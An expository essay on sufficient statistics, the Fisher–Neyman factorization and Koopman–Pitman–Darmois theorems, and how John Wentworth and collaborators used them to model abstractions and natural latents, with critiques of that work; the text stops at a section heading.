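# Sufficient statistics, the Fisher–Neyman factorization and abstractions as summaries

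## What is a sufficient statistic, and how does the factorization criterion recognise one?

A sufficient statistic is a summary of data that keeps all the information the data carry about an unknown. For example, someone estimating a coin's bias from ten flips can keep only the number of heads and discard the order of the flips without losing any information about the bias. The British statistician Ronald Fisher introduced the idea in the early 1920s. The factorization criterion, named after him and the Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman, is the usual way to recognise such a summary. It checks whether the probability of the data splits in a particular way into two factors, only one of which involves the unknown.

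Researchers who study how agents form concepts took up the idea of sufficiency because concepts are similar summaries. The concept "tree" replaces an enormous amount of detail and still supports most of what people want to predict about trees. John Wentworth, later with David Lorell, built on sufficiency to describe abstractions as summaries that different agents would share, called natural latents.

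### Model, parameter, likelihood, statistic

In statistics, a model is a family of probability distributions for the data, one for each value of a parameter θ. P(x | θ) is the probability of the data set x when the parameter has the value θ. When x is fixed and θ varies, P(x | θ) is called the likelihood of θ. A statistic is any function T of the data, such as the number of heads in a series of coin flips, the result of the first flip, or the length of the longest run. Hand (2015), in *From evidence to understanding*, credits Fisher with introducing "parameter" and "statistic" as separate terms, at a time when writers used one word, such as "mean", for both the true value and the value computed from a sample.

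The running example is the coin, modelled as ten independent flips with the same chance θ of heads each time. Every sequence with seven heads and three tails therefore has the same probability, θ⁷(1 − θ)³.

### Three forms of one definition

A statistic T is sufficient for θ if the distribution of the data, given the value of T, does not depend on θ. For the coin, let T be the number of heads in ten flips, and suppose it is seven. Seven heads can occur in 120 different orders. Each order has probability θ⁷(1 − θ)³, and the probability of seven heads is 120 times that, so each order has probability 1/120 given seven heads. If θ is 0.7, a particular order has probability about 0.0022 and seven heads has probability about 0.267. For a fair coin, the figures are about 0.00098 and 0.117. The ratio is 1/120 in both cases, and for every other θ that makes seven heads possible.

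The Bayesian form of the definition treats θ as random, with a prior distribution π(θ) describing belief before the data are seen. The posterior distribution P(θ | x), which describes belief afterwards, is proportional to π(θ)P(x | θ). T is sufficient if, for every prior, the posterior depends on the data only through T. This follows from the first form, because P(x | θ) is then the probability of t = T(x) multiplied by the probability of x given t, and the latter is the same for every θ, so it cancels when the posterior is normalised.

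Hajek, in *On Basic Concepts of Statistics*, uses a prior on two points to argue in the other direction for discrete data. If T is not sufficient, there are two data sets with the same value of T, and two parameter values θ₁ and θ₂, such that the ratio P(x | θ₁)/P(x | θ₂) differs between the data sets. A prior with half its weight on each of θ₁ and θ₂ then gives the two data sets different posteriors, although T is the same. This cannot happen with the coin. If a fair coin and one with θ = 0.7 have equal prior weight, any sequence with seven heads raises the probability of the biased coin to about 0.69.

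A third form needs four quantities from information theory. With logarithms to base 2, their unit is the bit.

- Entropy, H(X) = −Σ P(x) log P(x), is the average uncertainty about X.
- Conditional entropy, H(X | Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once one knows Y.
- Mutual information, I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), is the average amount by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. It is symmetric in X and Y.
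- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)], measures how far P departs from Q, and is zero only when they agree.

In these terms T is sufficient if I(θ; T) = I(θ; X) for every prior. No function of the data can have more mutual information with θ than the data have, so the equation means that nothing has gone missing. The chain rule for mutual information shows why this matches the first form:

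I(θ; X) = I(θ; T) + I(θ; X | T).

The last term is the information about θ that the data still hold once T is known. It is zero exactly when the data and θ are independent given T. De Heide (2026), in *Statistical reduction before the target is known*, writes the same split in KL divergences for each value of θ, and averaging over the prior gives the line above. In the coin example, someone who knows only that there were seven heads lacks log₂ 120, or about 6.9, bits of information about the record, none of it about the bias.

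De Heide is mainly interested in data whose eventual use is not yet known. A decision problem is a finite set of actions with a loss for each combination of action and parameter value. When there are finitely many data sets and parameter values, T is sufficient if and only if, in every such problem, the lowest expected loss attainable from T equals the lowest attainable from the full data. The coin example illustrates one half of the proof. Someone who has only the count can write down seven heads and three tails in random order. This substitute record has the same distribution as the real one, whatever θ is, so any rule for acting on the real record has the same expected loss on the substitute. For the other half, de Heide shows that for every insufficient T there is a loss function under which the lowest expected loss is strictly higher from T than from the full data. The restriction to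 finite sets matters because the Bayesian and classical forms of sufficiency can differ in more general spaces.

Sufficiency depends on the model. If the chance of heads may change after the fifth of ten flips, the total number of heads is no longer sufficient, and we need separate counts for the first five and the last five. The order of the flips doesn't help estimate θ under the original model, but it can provide evidence against that model. Only 4 of the 120 possible orders of seven heads in ten flips put all the heads in one unbroken run, so seeing such a run casts some doubt on independence. *Conditioning on posterior samples for flexible frequentist goodness-of-fit testing* (Bhaduri, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method, called co-sufficient sampling. We hold a sufficient statistic at its observed value, generate new data sets from the conditional distribution,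 which has no unknown parameters, and check whether the real data stand out among them.

### The criterion and its proof

Working out a conditional distribution for each candidate summary is laborious. The factorization criterion replaces that work with an inspection of the likelihood. T is sufficient for θ if and only if there are non-negative functions g and h such that, for every x and θ,

P(x | θ) = g(T(x), θ) h(x).

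The factor h may depend on every detail of the data but not on θ. The factor g may depend on θ, but the data enter it only through T(x). (Some references, Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Factorization theorem* among them, use the two letters the other way round.)

For discrete data both directions take a few lines. Suppose first that T is sufficient. Since x determines T(x), the event X = x is the same as the event that X = x and T = T(x), and so

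P(x | θ) = P(T = T(x) | θ) · P(X = x | T = T(x)).

Because T is sufficient, the second factor does not depend on θ. We call the first factor g(T(x), θ) and the second h(x), which gives the factorization. If a value of T has probability zero under every θ, we set h to zero for the data sets that produce it.

Now suppose that the split holds. The probability that T = t is the sum of P(x′ | θ) over all data sets x′ with T(x′) = t. Every term has the factor g(t, θ), so the sum is g(t, θ)H(t), where H(t) is the sum of h(x′) over the same data sets. For any x among them, and any θ that gives t a positive probability,

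P(X = x | T = t, θ) = g(t, θ)h(x) / [g(t, θ)H(t)] = h(x)/H(t).

There is no θ on the right, so T is sufficient.

For the coin, the likelihood of a sequence with T heads is θ^T (1 − θ)^(10 − T). All of it can go into g, which leaves h(x) = 1. Then H(7) is the number of sequences with seven heads, and h(x)/H(7) is the 1/120 found earlier.

Dudley (2013), in *Sufficiency*, remarks that the definition can be hard to verify where a factorization is easy to find, and gives examples. If n measurements come from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, expanding the squares in the exponent shows that the likelihood depends on the data only through their sum and the sum of their squares, so those two numbers together are sufficient. If the variance is known, the sum of squares moves into the factor h, and the sum alone is sufficient. Normal distributions belong to the exponential family,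 where such short summaries are generally available. For n measurements spread uniformly between 0 and an unknown upper limit θ, the likelihood is 1/θⁿ if the largest measurement is no greater than θ and zero otherwise, so the largest measurement is sufficient.

### From Fisher to the general theorem

Fisher arrived at sufficiency through a disagreement with the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who had claimed that the mean of the absolute deviations is the best estimator of the spread of a normal distribution. As Hand recounts, Fisher showed that the mean of the squared deviations contains all the information about the spread. According to figures quoted in Fisher's *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics* (1922), Eddington's formula needs 14 per cent more observations to reach the same accuracy in large samples.

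The 1922 paper made a general criterion out of this case. Fisher held that "the object of statistical methods is the reduction of data", and he called a statistic sufficient if, once its value is known, the distribution of any other statistic no longer involves θ. He recognised that checking this condition would require knowing how the candidate is distributed jointly with an infinite number of other statistics. The paper factorizes the joint density of two estimates, but not the likelihood of the whole sample. *Two New Properties of Mathematical Likelihood* (Fisher, 1934) gave one direction of the modern criterion, that where a sufficient statistic exists, the likelihood is a function of the parameter and that statistic alone, apart from a factor free of the parameter. Neyman published a first form of the theorem in an Italian actuarial journal in 1935.

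Paul Halmos and Leonard Jimmie Savage gave the general form of the factorization criterion in 1949, and R. R. Bahadur removed a remaining restriction on h in 1954, according to Dudley's earlier lecture notes, *Sufficiency and Estimation* (2003). The general form covers both discrete and continuous data, provided the family has a common dominating measure, which is a single σ-finite measure against which every distribution in the model has a density. Counting measure serves for discrete data, and length or volume for continuous data. Under the same condition, T is also sufficient if and only if the likelihood ratio of any two distributions in the model depends on the data only through T.

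Without a common yardstick, there may be no likelihood to factor, and the test by pairs breaks down. *Sufficiency and Estimation* gives a counterexample in which the data are a single point x between 0 and 1, and the model contains every distribution that puts all its probability on countably many points. The reduced information is the class of events made up of the countable subsets of the interval and their complements. Any two distributions in the model put all their probability on a shared countable set, so events in this class determine their likelihood ratio, and the test by pairs succeeds. But sufficiency also requires a single formula, built from those events alone, that gives the conditional probability that x is at most 1/2 under every distribution in the model. Every x has positive probability under some distribution in the model, so the formula would have to equal 1 for each x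 up to 1/2 and 0 for each x beyond. No such formula exists, because the interval from 0 to 1/2 is neither countable nor the complement of a countable set. In families like this one, a reduction that contains a sufficient reduction can also fail to be sufficient. These problems do not arise in models with only countably many possible data sets, such as the coin's.

### The smallest sufficient summary

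The complete record of the ten flips is also a sufficient statistic, and so is the pair of counts of heads in the first five flips and the last five. The total is better than these because one can compute it from either one but cannot recover either from it. A sufficient statistic is minimal if one can compute it from every other sufficient statistic. Dudley's simplest example is a single observation x from a normal distribution with mean zero and unknown variance. Here x is sufficient, but |x| is too, because the sign of x gives no information about the variance.

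There is a general recipe for a minimal sufficient statistic, at least for discrete data. Fix a prior that gives every value of θ positive weight, and let the statistic be the entire posterior distribution. Its value is then a function of θ and not a number, which the definition allows. Bayes' rule, rearranged, reads

P(x | θ) = [P(θ | x)/π(θ)] · P(x),

where P(x) is the average of P(x | θ) over the prior. The bracket involves the data only through the posterior, and P(x) does not involve θ. This is a factorization, so the posterior is sufficient. To see that it is minimal, take any sufficient statistic S and write the likelihood as g(S(x), θ)h(x). The factor h(x) cancels from Bayes' rule, and what remains lets one compute the posterior from S(x) alone.

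Bhaduri and colleagues state the result for any positive prior and build their test on it, conditioning on a large number of draws from the posterior in place of the posterior itself. The unknown can also be a second random variable Y rather than a parameter, as in *A Bayesian approach to compatibility, improvement, and pooling of quantum states* (2011), where the map from x to P(Y | X = x) is a minimal sufficient statistic of X for Y.

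Two data sets lead to the same posterior exactly when their likelihoods are proportional, with one constant for all θ. Likelihood ratios therefore distinguish the same data sets as posteriors do. To compute them, we choose a reference value θ₀ under which every data set is possible and take P(x | θ)/P(x | θ₀) for each θ. For the coin, with θ₀ = 0.5, the ratio for θ = 0.7 is 1.4^T × 0.6^(10 − T). Each additional head multiplies this ratio by 7/3, so different numbers of heads always give different ratios, and the number of heads T is minimal.

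A minimal sufficient statistic need not be small. If no two data sets have proportional likelihoods, as de Heide points out, every sufficient statistic is a relabelling of the full data, and a person who wants to keep every later decision open can discard nothing. A coarser summary is possible only for someone who accepts approximate preservation or a narrower class of decisions. The Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, comes close to this extreme. *Version-Robust Methods for Identifying Minimal Sufficient Statistics* (Cavalcante and Patriota, 2026) shows that when its centre is unknown, the minimal sufficient statistic is the whole sample in sorted order. The Cauchy distribution is therefore a counterexample to a claim in the abstract for Fisher's November 1921 talk to the Royal Society, that maximum likelihood, the method of choosing the θ with the highest likelihood,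 always yields sufficient statistics. By the time the paper appeared, Fisher said only that he believed this and admitted that he had no rigorous proof. In the Cauchy case, many different sorted samples share the same maximum likelihood estimate, so the estimate is not sufficient.

Cavalcante and Patriota prove that a textbook test for minimal sufficiency is wrong in its general form. Under this test, which they cite from well-known texts by Schervish and Wasserman, T is minimal sufficient if T(x) = T(y) exactly when the densities at x and y are proportional, with a constant that does not depend on θ.

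Their counterexample uses a sample of two or more measurements from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and variance 1, for which the sum is sufficient. A density is only fixed up to sets of probability zero, so changing its value at a single point doesn't change the distribution. For each θ, the counterexample sets the density to zero at one point g(θ) of the sample space, with g chosen so that it reaches every point. For any two different samples x and y, the density is then zero at y but not at x for some θ, so no two samples have proportional densities. By the textbook test, the whole sample would be minimal sufficient. It is not, because the sum is sufficient and the separate measurements cannot be recovered from it. The usual proof goes wrong by applying the factorization theorem at every point. For continuous data, the theorem only gives equality outside a set of probability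 zero. That set can differ from one θ to the next, and uncountably many such sets can together cover the whole sample space.

The same trick makes the posterior recipe fail if one compares posterior densities point by point. If g is one-to-one, the posterior density for each sample has a hole at a single value of θ, and that value identifies the entire sample. The posteriors for two samples with equal sums still agree as distributions, because changing a density at a single point does not change the distribution.

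Cavalcante and Patriota's simplest repair applies when T is already known to be sufficient, which factorization usually settles. T is then minimal if there is a countable set of parameter values, such as the rational ones, for which any two samples with proportional densities across that set have the same T. Countably many sets of probability zero together have probability zero, so changing each density on such a set cannot invalidate this test. This version holds for the sample spaces that statisticians ordinarily meet. The textbook test is valid under a condition that dates back to Sato in 1996. Densities that vary continuously with θ, such as the normal density in its usual form, meet that condition.

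## When can a large body of data be summed up in a few numbers?

The number of heads is a sufficient statistic for a coin's bias, so one number is enough however many times someone flips the coin. For the Cauchy distribution, the minimal sufficient statistic is the whole sorted sample, so a thousand measurements need a thousand numbers. By the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, under conditions on smoothness and range, only exponential families have a sufficient statistic whose length stays fixed as the sample grows. The coin model is an exponential family and the Cauchy is not. Georges Darmois, Bernard Koopman and Edwin Pitman published versions of the theorem in 1935 and 1936.

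### Exponential families and the theorem

A family of distributions is exponential if we can write its densities (or its probabilities, for discrete data) as

P(x | θ) = C(θ) h(x) exp[η₁(θ)T₁(x) + … + ηₖ(θ)Tₖ(x)].

The functions T depend only on the data, the functions η depend only on the parameter, and C(θ) makes the total probability 1. The order of the family is the smallest k for which it can be written in this form. A single coin flip, with x = 1 for heads and 0 for tails, has probability (1 − θ) exp[x log(θ/(1 − θ))], so the coin's family has order 1.

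The normal distribution with unknown mean μ and variance σ² has order 2. Its density has −(x − μ)²/(2σ²) in the exponent, and expanding the square gives

P(x | μ, σ²) = C(μ, σ²) exp[(μ/σ²)x − (1/(2σ²))x²],

where C(μ, σ²) = exp[−μ²/(2σ²)]/√(2πσ²). The two functions of the data are x and x², with coefficients μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²).

One direction of the theorem is now easy to prove. The density of n independent measurements is a product, so the exponents add, and the factor containing the parameter depends on the data only through the k sums ΣT₁(xᵢ), …, ΣTₖ(xᵢ). Those sums are therefore sufficient for every n, by the factorization criterion. For example, the samples (1, 2, 4) and (3, 2 + √2, 2 − √2) both have sum 7 and sum of squares 21. Every normal distribution gives them the same density, so the difference between them carries no information about μ or σ².

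The converse needs more care. Dudley (2013), in *Exponential families*, gives a precise version for continuous data. Suppose that:

- the n measurements are independent and have the same distribution;
- for every θ, the density is continuous and positive throughout one connected open region, which does not change with θ;
- the densities have bounded, continuous first derivatives (when k = 1, continuity of the densities is enough);
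- for some n greater than k, a continuous statistic made of k numbers satisfies the factorization criterion at every point.

Then the family is exponential, of order at most k.

The case of two independent measurements and a one-number summary shows why sufficiency leads to an exponential family, if everything is differentiable. Let φ(x, θ) = log[P(x | θ)/P(x | θ₀)], where θ₀ is a fixed reference value. If T(x₁, x₂) is sufficient, then φ(x₁, θ) + φ(x₂, θ) depends on the data only through T, so for every θ the sum is constant along any curve on which T is constant. The direction of the curve therefore determines the ratio of φ′(x₁, θ) to φ′(x₂, θ), where φ′ is the derivative in x. Since the curve is the same for every θ, so is the ratio. Fixing x₂ at some value c gives φ′(x, θ) = φ′(c, θ)r(x), where r does not depend on θ. Integrating over x gives φ(x, θ) = η(θ)g(x) + b(θ), which is an exponential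 family of order 1.

Pitman proved that if a sufficient statistic exists, the density must be of "a certain type". According to *A note on sufficient statistics and the exponential family* (1971), Pitman and Koopman both assumed that densities were at least differentiable in x and in θ. Dudley points out that Fisher had stated the claim in a strong form, in which a family must be exponential if it has a sufficient statistic shorter than the data at even one sample size.

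### What goes wrong without the conditions

The condition on the range excludes the uniform distribution between 0 and an unknown θ. The largest measurement in a sample is sufficient for this family at every sample size, but the family is not exponential. In an exponential family, the exponential factor is never zero, so h(x) alone determines where the density is zero, and h(x) does not depend on θ. The uniform density is zero above θ, so its range changes with θ.

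Dudley gives an example of why the region must be connected. Let measurements fall either between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3. One parameter sets the probability of the lower interval, and another sets how steeply the density rises within each interval. This is an exponential family of order 2, but for two measurements the single number x₁ + x₂ is sufficient. Because of the gap, the sum also shows how many measurements fell in each interval. A total below 2 means that both fell in the lower interval, a total between 2 and 4 means one in each, and a total above 4 means that both fell in the upper one. With more intervals, spaced further apart, the same approach works for any chosen sample size.

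Without a smoothness requirement, the number of values in a summary is meaningless. Alternating the digits of 0.123 and 0.456 gives 0.142536, from which anyone can recover both. The same method can combine a million measurements into one number, which would be "sufficient" for any family. Requiring the statistic to be continuous does not quite prevent this. Dudley cites a 1964 construction by J. L. Denny of a continuous function that turns m numbers into one and is one-to-one outside a set of probability zero. Dudley's version therefore requires the factorization to hold at every point, whereas the usual criterion requires it only almost everywhere.

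Another remedy is to limit how fast the statistic can change. Hipp (1974), in *Sufficient Statistics and Exponential Families*, considers locally Lipschitz functions that summarize two or more observations in one number. Locally Lipschitz means that near any point, the change in the summary is at most a constant times the change in the data. If the densities are positive on the whole real line, such a summary is sufficient only when the family is exponential. A theorem of Eugene Dynkin puts the smoothness condition on the densities instead. If they have continuous derivatives and some sufficient statistic is not equivalent to the sorted sample, the family is exponential. Denny (1969), in *Note on a Theorem of Dynkin on the Dimension of Sufficient Statistics*, showed that this fails for densities that are only Lipschitz, even if the statistic is continuous and minimal.

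For discrete data, how many numbers a summary contains means little, because a single whole number from 0 to 1,023 can encode the complete record of ten coin flips.

The Cauchy distribution meets all of Dudley's conditions on the densities, but its samples have no short summary. Its log-density is −log(1 + (x − θ)²) plus a constant. In an exponential family of order k, every log-likelihood ratio φ(x, θ) is a combination of the same k functions of x and a constant. Cauchy log-densities with different centres θ are linearly independent, so no finite set of functions can produce them all. The family is therefore not exponential, and by the theorem, no smooth exact summary of n observations can use fewer than n numbers.

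The result also depends on what the summary has to preserve. *Generalized Fisher-Darmois-Koopman-Pitman Theorem* (2022) replaces the ordinary likelihood with functions that statisticians use to make estimates less sensitive to outliers. Under this altered definition of sufficiency, the families of distributions with a fixed number of sufficient statistics follow power laws.

### Diaconis's paradox

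Statistics is useful because it reduces large amounts of data to a few numbers, but exponential families are only a small part of modern statistics. *Sufficient statistic paradox* quotes the statistician Persi Diaconis, who concluded in 1988 that the theorem suggests such a reduction is impossible unless nature follows "highly specialized laws which no one really believes". He proposed that the summary could instead grow with the data, or keep only nearly all the information.

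For smooth, independent and identically distributed measurements, an exact summary either needs as many numbers as there are measurements or can stop growing. If it grew like the logarithm of the sample size n, it would at some point be shorter than the data. The distributions would then form an exponential family, and a fixed number of sums would be enough for every larger sample. A summary can grow slowly when the measurements are of different kinds. In Wentworth's example, a series of measurements on a car occasionally includes a new kind of measurement, which adds a component to the summary.

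Data can be summed up in a few numbers much more often if the summary only has to be approximate. With a flat prior and 1,000 Cauchy measurements, the posterior for the centre θ is usually close to a bell curve around the maximum likelihood estimate, with a standard deviation of about √(2/1000), or 0.045. The estimate alone can then replace the thousand measurements with little loss of information. Over such a narrow range of θ, the Cauchy family behaves like an exponential family, because the log-likelihood ratio of each measurement is nearly (θ − θ₀) times a single function of x, apart from terms whose total is almost the same in every large sample.

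### Wentworth's generalization

In 2021 Wentworth extended the theorem to data that need not be identically distributed or even independent, in order to learn what form abstractions take. If an abstraction is a short summary of a large system, one might use a theorem about short summaries to learn something about the distributions behind the system.

The starting point is a set of observables X₁, …, Xₙ, a parameter θ, and a sufficient statistic G(X) made of D numbers. The posterior is a function of every sufficient statistic, so one can compute it from G(X). Wentworth compares the posterior at each θ with its value at an arbitrary reference θ₀, on a logarithmic scale. Bayes' rule gives

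log[P(θ | X)/P(θ₀ | X)] = log[P(X | θ)/P(X | θ₀)] + log[π(θ)/π(θ₀)].

The normalising constant has cancelled. The last term does not involve the data, so we can subtract it and still have something computable from G(X). If the observables are independent given θ, the remaining term splits into a sum:

log[P(X₁ | θ)/P(X₁ | θ₀)] + … + log[P(Xₙ | θ)/P(Xₙ | θ₀)] = F(G(X)).

Each term on the left depends on a single observable and is a list with one entry for every value of θ. D numbers determine the sum of all n lists. Wentworth calls this an additive summary equation, and the theorem comes from asking when it has a solution.

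When the observables are independent and each is a single number, a small change in one moves the total in some direction in the space of lists. Since D numbers determine the total, at most D of these directions can be independent at any point. At a point where the number of independent directions is largest, we can hold fixed the observables that produce them. Their directions stay the same while the other observables vary, because each direction depends only on its own observable. The others can then move the total only within the space spanned by those directions, since any other movement would push the number of independent directions above its maximum. So each remaining term has the form f(θ) · gᵢ(Xᵢ) plus a part that doesn't depend on the data, with the same vector f(θ) in every term.

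Exponentiating gives Wentworth's result for independent data:

P(X | θ) = [1/Z(θ)] · exp[f(θ) · Σ gᵢ(Xᵢ)] · ∏ P(Xᵢ | θ₀) · ∏′ P(Xⱼ | θ).

The sum and the first product run over the ordinary observables, and the product ∏′ runs over at most D exceptional ones, whose distributions can depend on θ in any way. For example, if the results of 100 different experiments depend on one physical constant and three numbers summarise them all (D = 3), at least 97 of the experiments must fit the exponential form.

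Exceptions do occur. Suppose 99 instruments measure θ with normal errors of equal known variance, and one more has Cauchy errors. The Cauchy reading never fits the form, but together with the sum of the other 99 it is sufficient, so two numbers are enough. The same kind of summary works for any distribution of Wentworth's form, but it leaves a gap in the converse, because keeping the exceptional observables and the vector of sums may take 2D numbers, while the theorem began with D.

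The most general version drops the independence assumption. The observables form a causal network (a Bayes net), in which each depends directly only on a few "parents" and on θ. Each term in the sum now involves an observable and its parents, so freezing one observable no longer isolates a single term, and exceptions occur in groups of neighbouring observables. If each observable has at most k others in its Markov blanket (its parents, its children and its children's other parents), there are fewer than k²D exceptions. In Wentworth's example, a circuit of NAND gates, each gate has two inputs, feeds two further gates, and shares each of those with one other parent, so k = 6 and the bound is 36D. With a million gates and a ten-number summary, fewer than 360 gates could be exceptions. The theorem is about continuous variables, so the circuit only illustrates how sparse a network can be. If a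 hub is connected to most of the other variables, its Markov blanket could include nearly all of them, and the bound would be too large to be useful.

If the data are independent and identically distributed and D is smaller than n, there are no exceptions. At least one observable must fit the form, and the others have the same distribution, so they fit it too. Wentworth considered this strictly stronger than the usual theorem because it needs only one finite sample size, but Fisher's claim and Dudley's theorem already needed only one.

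Wentworth's statement omits two of the classical conditions. The first is that the range of each observable must not depend on θ, which the logarithms in the proof require. Without this condition, the uniform distribution is a counterexample. The second is differentiability, which Wentworth said the proof assumes in reply to a reader who objected that one number can encode many.

### From the theorem to abstractions

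Wentworth concluded that most abstractions should mostly have exponential-family form. Interactions in physics are local, so sparse causal networks should describe most systems well, and where such a system has a short summary, the theorem gives the exponential-family form. The proof covers exact sufficient statistics. Wentworth also expected approximate summaries of approximately sparse systems to give approximately exponential-family distributions, reasoning that every step of the proof is smooth, but gave no bound on the error. Large samples from the Cauchy family have good one-number summaries, yet no low-order exponential family fits it well over a wide range of θ. Any theorem about approximation would therefore have to specify the range of θ on which the exponential-family form holds.

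In a March 2023 review of Wentworth's research, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected to the assumption that a small G exists. He argued that it comes close to assuming the conclusion, because the open question was why short, simple summaries turn up so often in the world. In an earlier discussion, Wentworth had thought the theorem reduced this question to whether θ is small. Soares replied that the result depends mainly on the existence of G, which is a much stronger assumption than the existence of a small θ. Wentworth agreed that this was a large gap in the theorems and admitted that he had repeatedly confused the two assumptions.

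Soares was right about this, as the Cauchy distribution proves. Its parameter θ is a single number, but its smallest exact summary is as long as the data. Wentworth later replied to the review that the discussions had taken place when his estimate of how widely his mathematics applied was at a peak, and that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend the results to finite approximations.

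In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) formally proved the theorem, though some regularity conditions still need to be clarified. They also extended it to Markov random fields, which are networks whose links have no direction. But they found no theorem showing that the summaries in Wentworth's theory of abstraction are low-dimensional, which is the assumption Soares had singled out.

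A more direct attempt to connect the theorem to abstractions had meanwhile run into trouble. Wentworth (2022), in *Maxent and Abstractions*, gave two partial arguments that the details of a system, given its abstractions, follow a maximum-entropy distribution. This is the most uncertain distribution compatible with certain fixed averages, and it has exponential form. In statistical mechanics, for example, fixing the average energy of a gas gives probabilities that fall exponentially with energy. One argument, which Wentworth called hand-wavy but had checked on small systems, starts from the Telephone Theorem, a result about which information survives over long distances.

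The other argument uses the generalized theorem. A procedure repeatedly picks one variable and redraws it at random given all the others. Information survives only if it was present in more than one place. Wentworth treated the initial state as the parameter, the final state as the data and the surviving information as the summary. If that information is low-dimensional and the final state still factors over the original sparse network, the exponential form follows, apart from exceptions. Wentworth later told Chan, Lang and Jenner that the proof of the factorization was wrong, and gave an 80 per cent chance that the whole maximum-entropy statement is false. Based on those conversations, they reported that the generalized theorem's relevance to abstractions had become unclear.

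## How do natural latents turn a summary into an abstraction that two agents share?

A sufficient statistic is a summary for someone who has already chosen a model and an unknown, whereas the natural abstraction hypothesis is about summaries that different minds would reach independently. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, stated it as two claims. The first is that, for most physical systems, the information relevant far from the system fits into a summary with many fewer dimensions than the system itself. For example, a gear consists of a huge number of atoms, but its rotation angle is enough to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. The second is that a wide variety of minds will learn to reason with approximately the same summaries, which are the objects and concepts of everyday human thought.

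Wentworth's interest came from AI alignment. People care about trees, cars and other people, not about the states of particles, so specifying what people want would be easier if AI systems formed the same concepts. Wentworth regarded the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim, but computing the summaries by brute force was intractable even in a simulation, so the work began with theorems.

### The Telephone Theorem

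*The Telephone Theorem*, which Wentworth published later in 2021, compares physical systems to the game of Telephone, in which people whisper a message down a line and it usually arrives garbled. Suppose we want to infer a toaster's temperature from a thermometer some distance away. The toaster affects the thermometer only through the layers of air in between. Let M₁ be the state of the toaster and M₂, M₃, … the states of successive layers. These states form a Markov chain, meaning that each is independent of all earlier states given the one just before it.

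The mutual information between M₁ and Mₙ can only fall as n grows, and it can't fall below zero. If it is finite at the start, it must therefore approach a limit, and the loss at each step must shrink towards zero. For a Markov chain, that loss is

I(M₁; Mₙ) − I(M₁; Mₙ₊₁) = I(M₁; Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁).

If a step loses nothing, the right-hand side is zero, so M₁ is independent of Mₙ given Mₙ₊₁. It is also independent of Mₙ₊₁ given Mₙ, because of the Markov property. Together these give

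P(M₁ | Mₙ) = P(M₁ | Mₙ, Mₙ₊₁) = P(M₁ | Mₙ₊₁).

Both layers therefore give the same posterior for M₁. Lang proves in *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* that, for variables with finitely many values, a step preserves all the information about M₁ exactly when the two posteriors agree with probability 1. The posterior is the minimal sufficient statistic of Mₙ for M₁, so the theorem describes how minimal sufficient statistics converge along a chain.

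Wentworth uses the term "deterministic constraint" for a quantity that is equal in neighbouring layers. In a closed box of gas, the layers can be snapshots at successive times. The energy, the number of molecules and the volume are the same in every snapshot, while chaos wipes out the other details of the molecules' motion.

Usually every step loses some information, and the posteriors get closer together without becoming equal. In Wentworth's example, someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, then two more to match each of those, and so on. Every cut has an independent normal error with standard deviation σ. After n rounds there are 2ⁿ strings, and their average length is the best summary of the original length. Round n adds σ²/2ⁿ to the variance of that average, so the total never exceeds σ². Even after infinitely many rounds, the strings tell us as much about the original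 length as one measurement of it with error σ. But the averages of two successive rounds have zero probability of being equal.

After proving the theorem, Wentworth called the claim that distant information has a low-dimensional summary "basically proven", while noting that the proofs had not yet addressed the summary's dimension. Chan, Lang and Jenner objected in *Natural Abstractions* that low dimension was the claim itself. For example, the theorem applies to a chain in which every layer is a perfect copy of M₁, but the posterior identifies M₁ completely, so the summary is as large as the original system. Wentworth conceded that the claim had been too strong. Intuitions from physics had suggested that deterministic constraints are low-dimensional in practice, but Wentworth now doubted that this was true in general.

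Chan, Lang and Jenner also pointed out that the theorem is about an infinite limit, whereas most useful abstractions matter at finite distances. A gear's rotation speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise erases that information long before it could reach another galaxy. The theorem also doesn't involve a second mind, so it can't show that different minds use the same summaries.

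### Two agents with the same predictions

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) compare two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same two observables, X₁ and X₂, such as two separate regions of space. They agree exactly on the joint distribution of X₁ and X₂. Each model also has a latent, an unobserved variable that explains the observables, and these latents, Λ_A and Λ_B, may be entirely different. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine had popularised the problem that two theories can make identical predictions but have very different internal structures. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses.

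Their answer depends on two properties of a latent Λ:

- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ. For example, rolls of a die with an unknown bias are independent once one knows the bias.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂. In other words, there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1. One can tell the colour of a bicycle in a photograph, for example, from any of several small patches.

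A natural latent has both properties. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice's and Bob's latents both mediate, because people who build such models usually want the latents to explain all the interaction between the observables. Each latent only has to mediate under its own agent's model, so neither agent needs to have found the true causes.

Many pairs of observables have no exact natural latent. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are fair coins that match 90 per cent of the time. All four combinations of heads and tails can occur, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal only if both functions are constant. A constant doesn't mediate, because the coins are correlated. X₁ itself satisfies mediation but not redundancy, because about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about X₁ remain once X₂ is known. An exact natural latent exists only when some quantity can be computed from either observable and the observables are independent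 given its value.

The agents must also divide the world into observables in the same way. Chan, Lang and Jenner describe two particles that are always on the same side of a line. If the observables are the two positions, each one reveals the side. If the observables are instead the centre of mass and the displacement between the particles, only the centre of mass reveals it, so the redundancy disappears. Physicists use both descriptions. Wentworth answered that physical locality strongly favours some divisions over others, but Jenner doubted that this would rule out descriptions such as the centre of mass.

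### Why a mediator determines anything redundant

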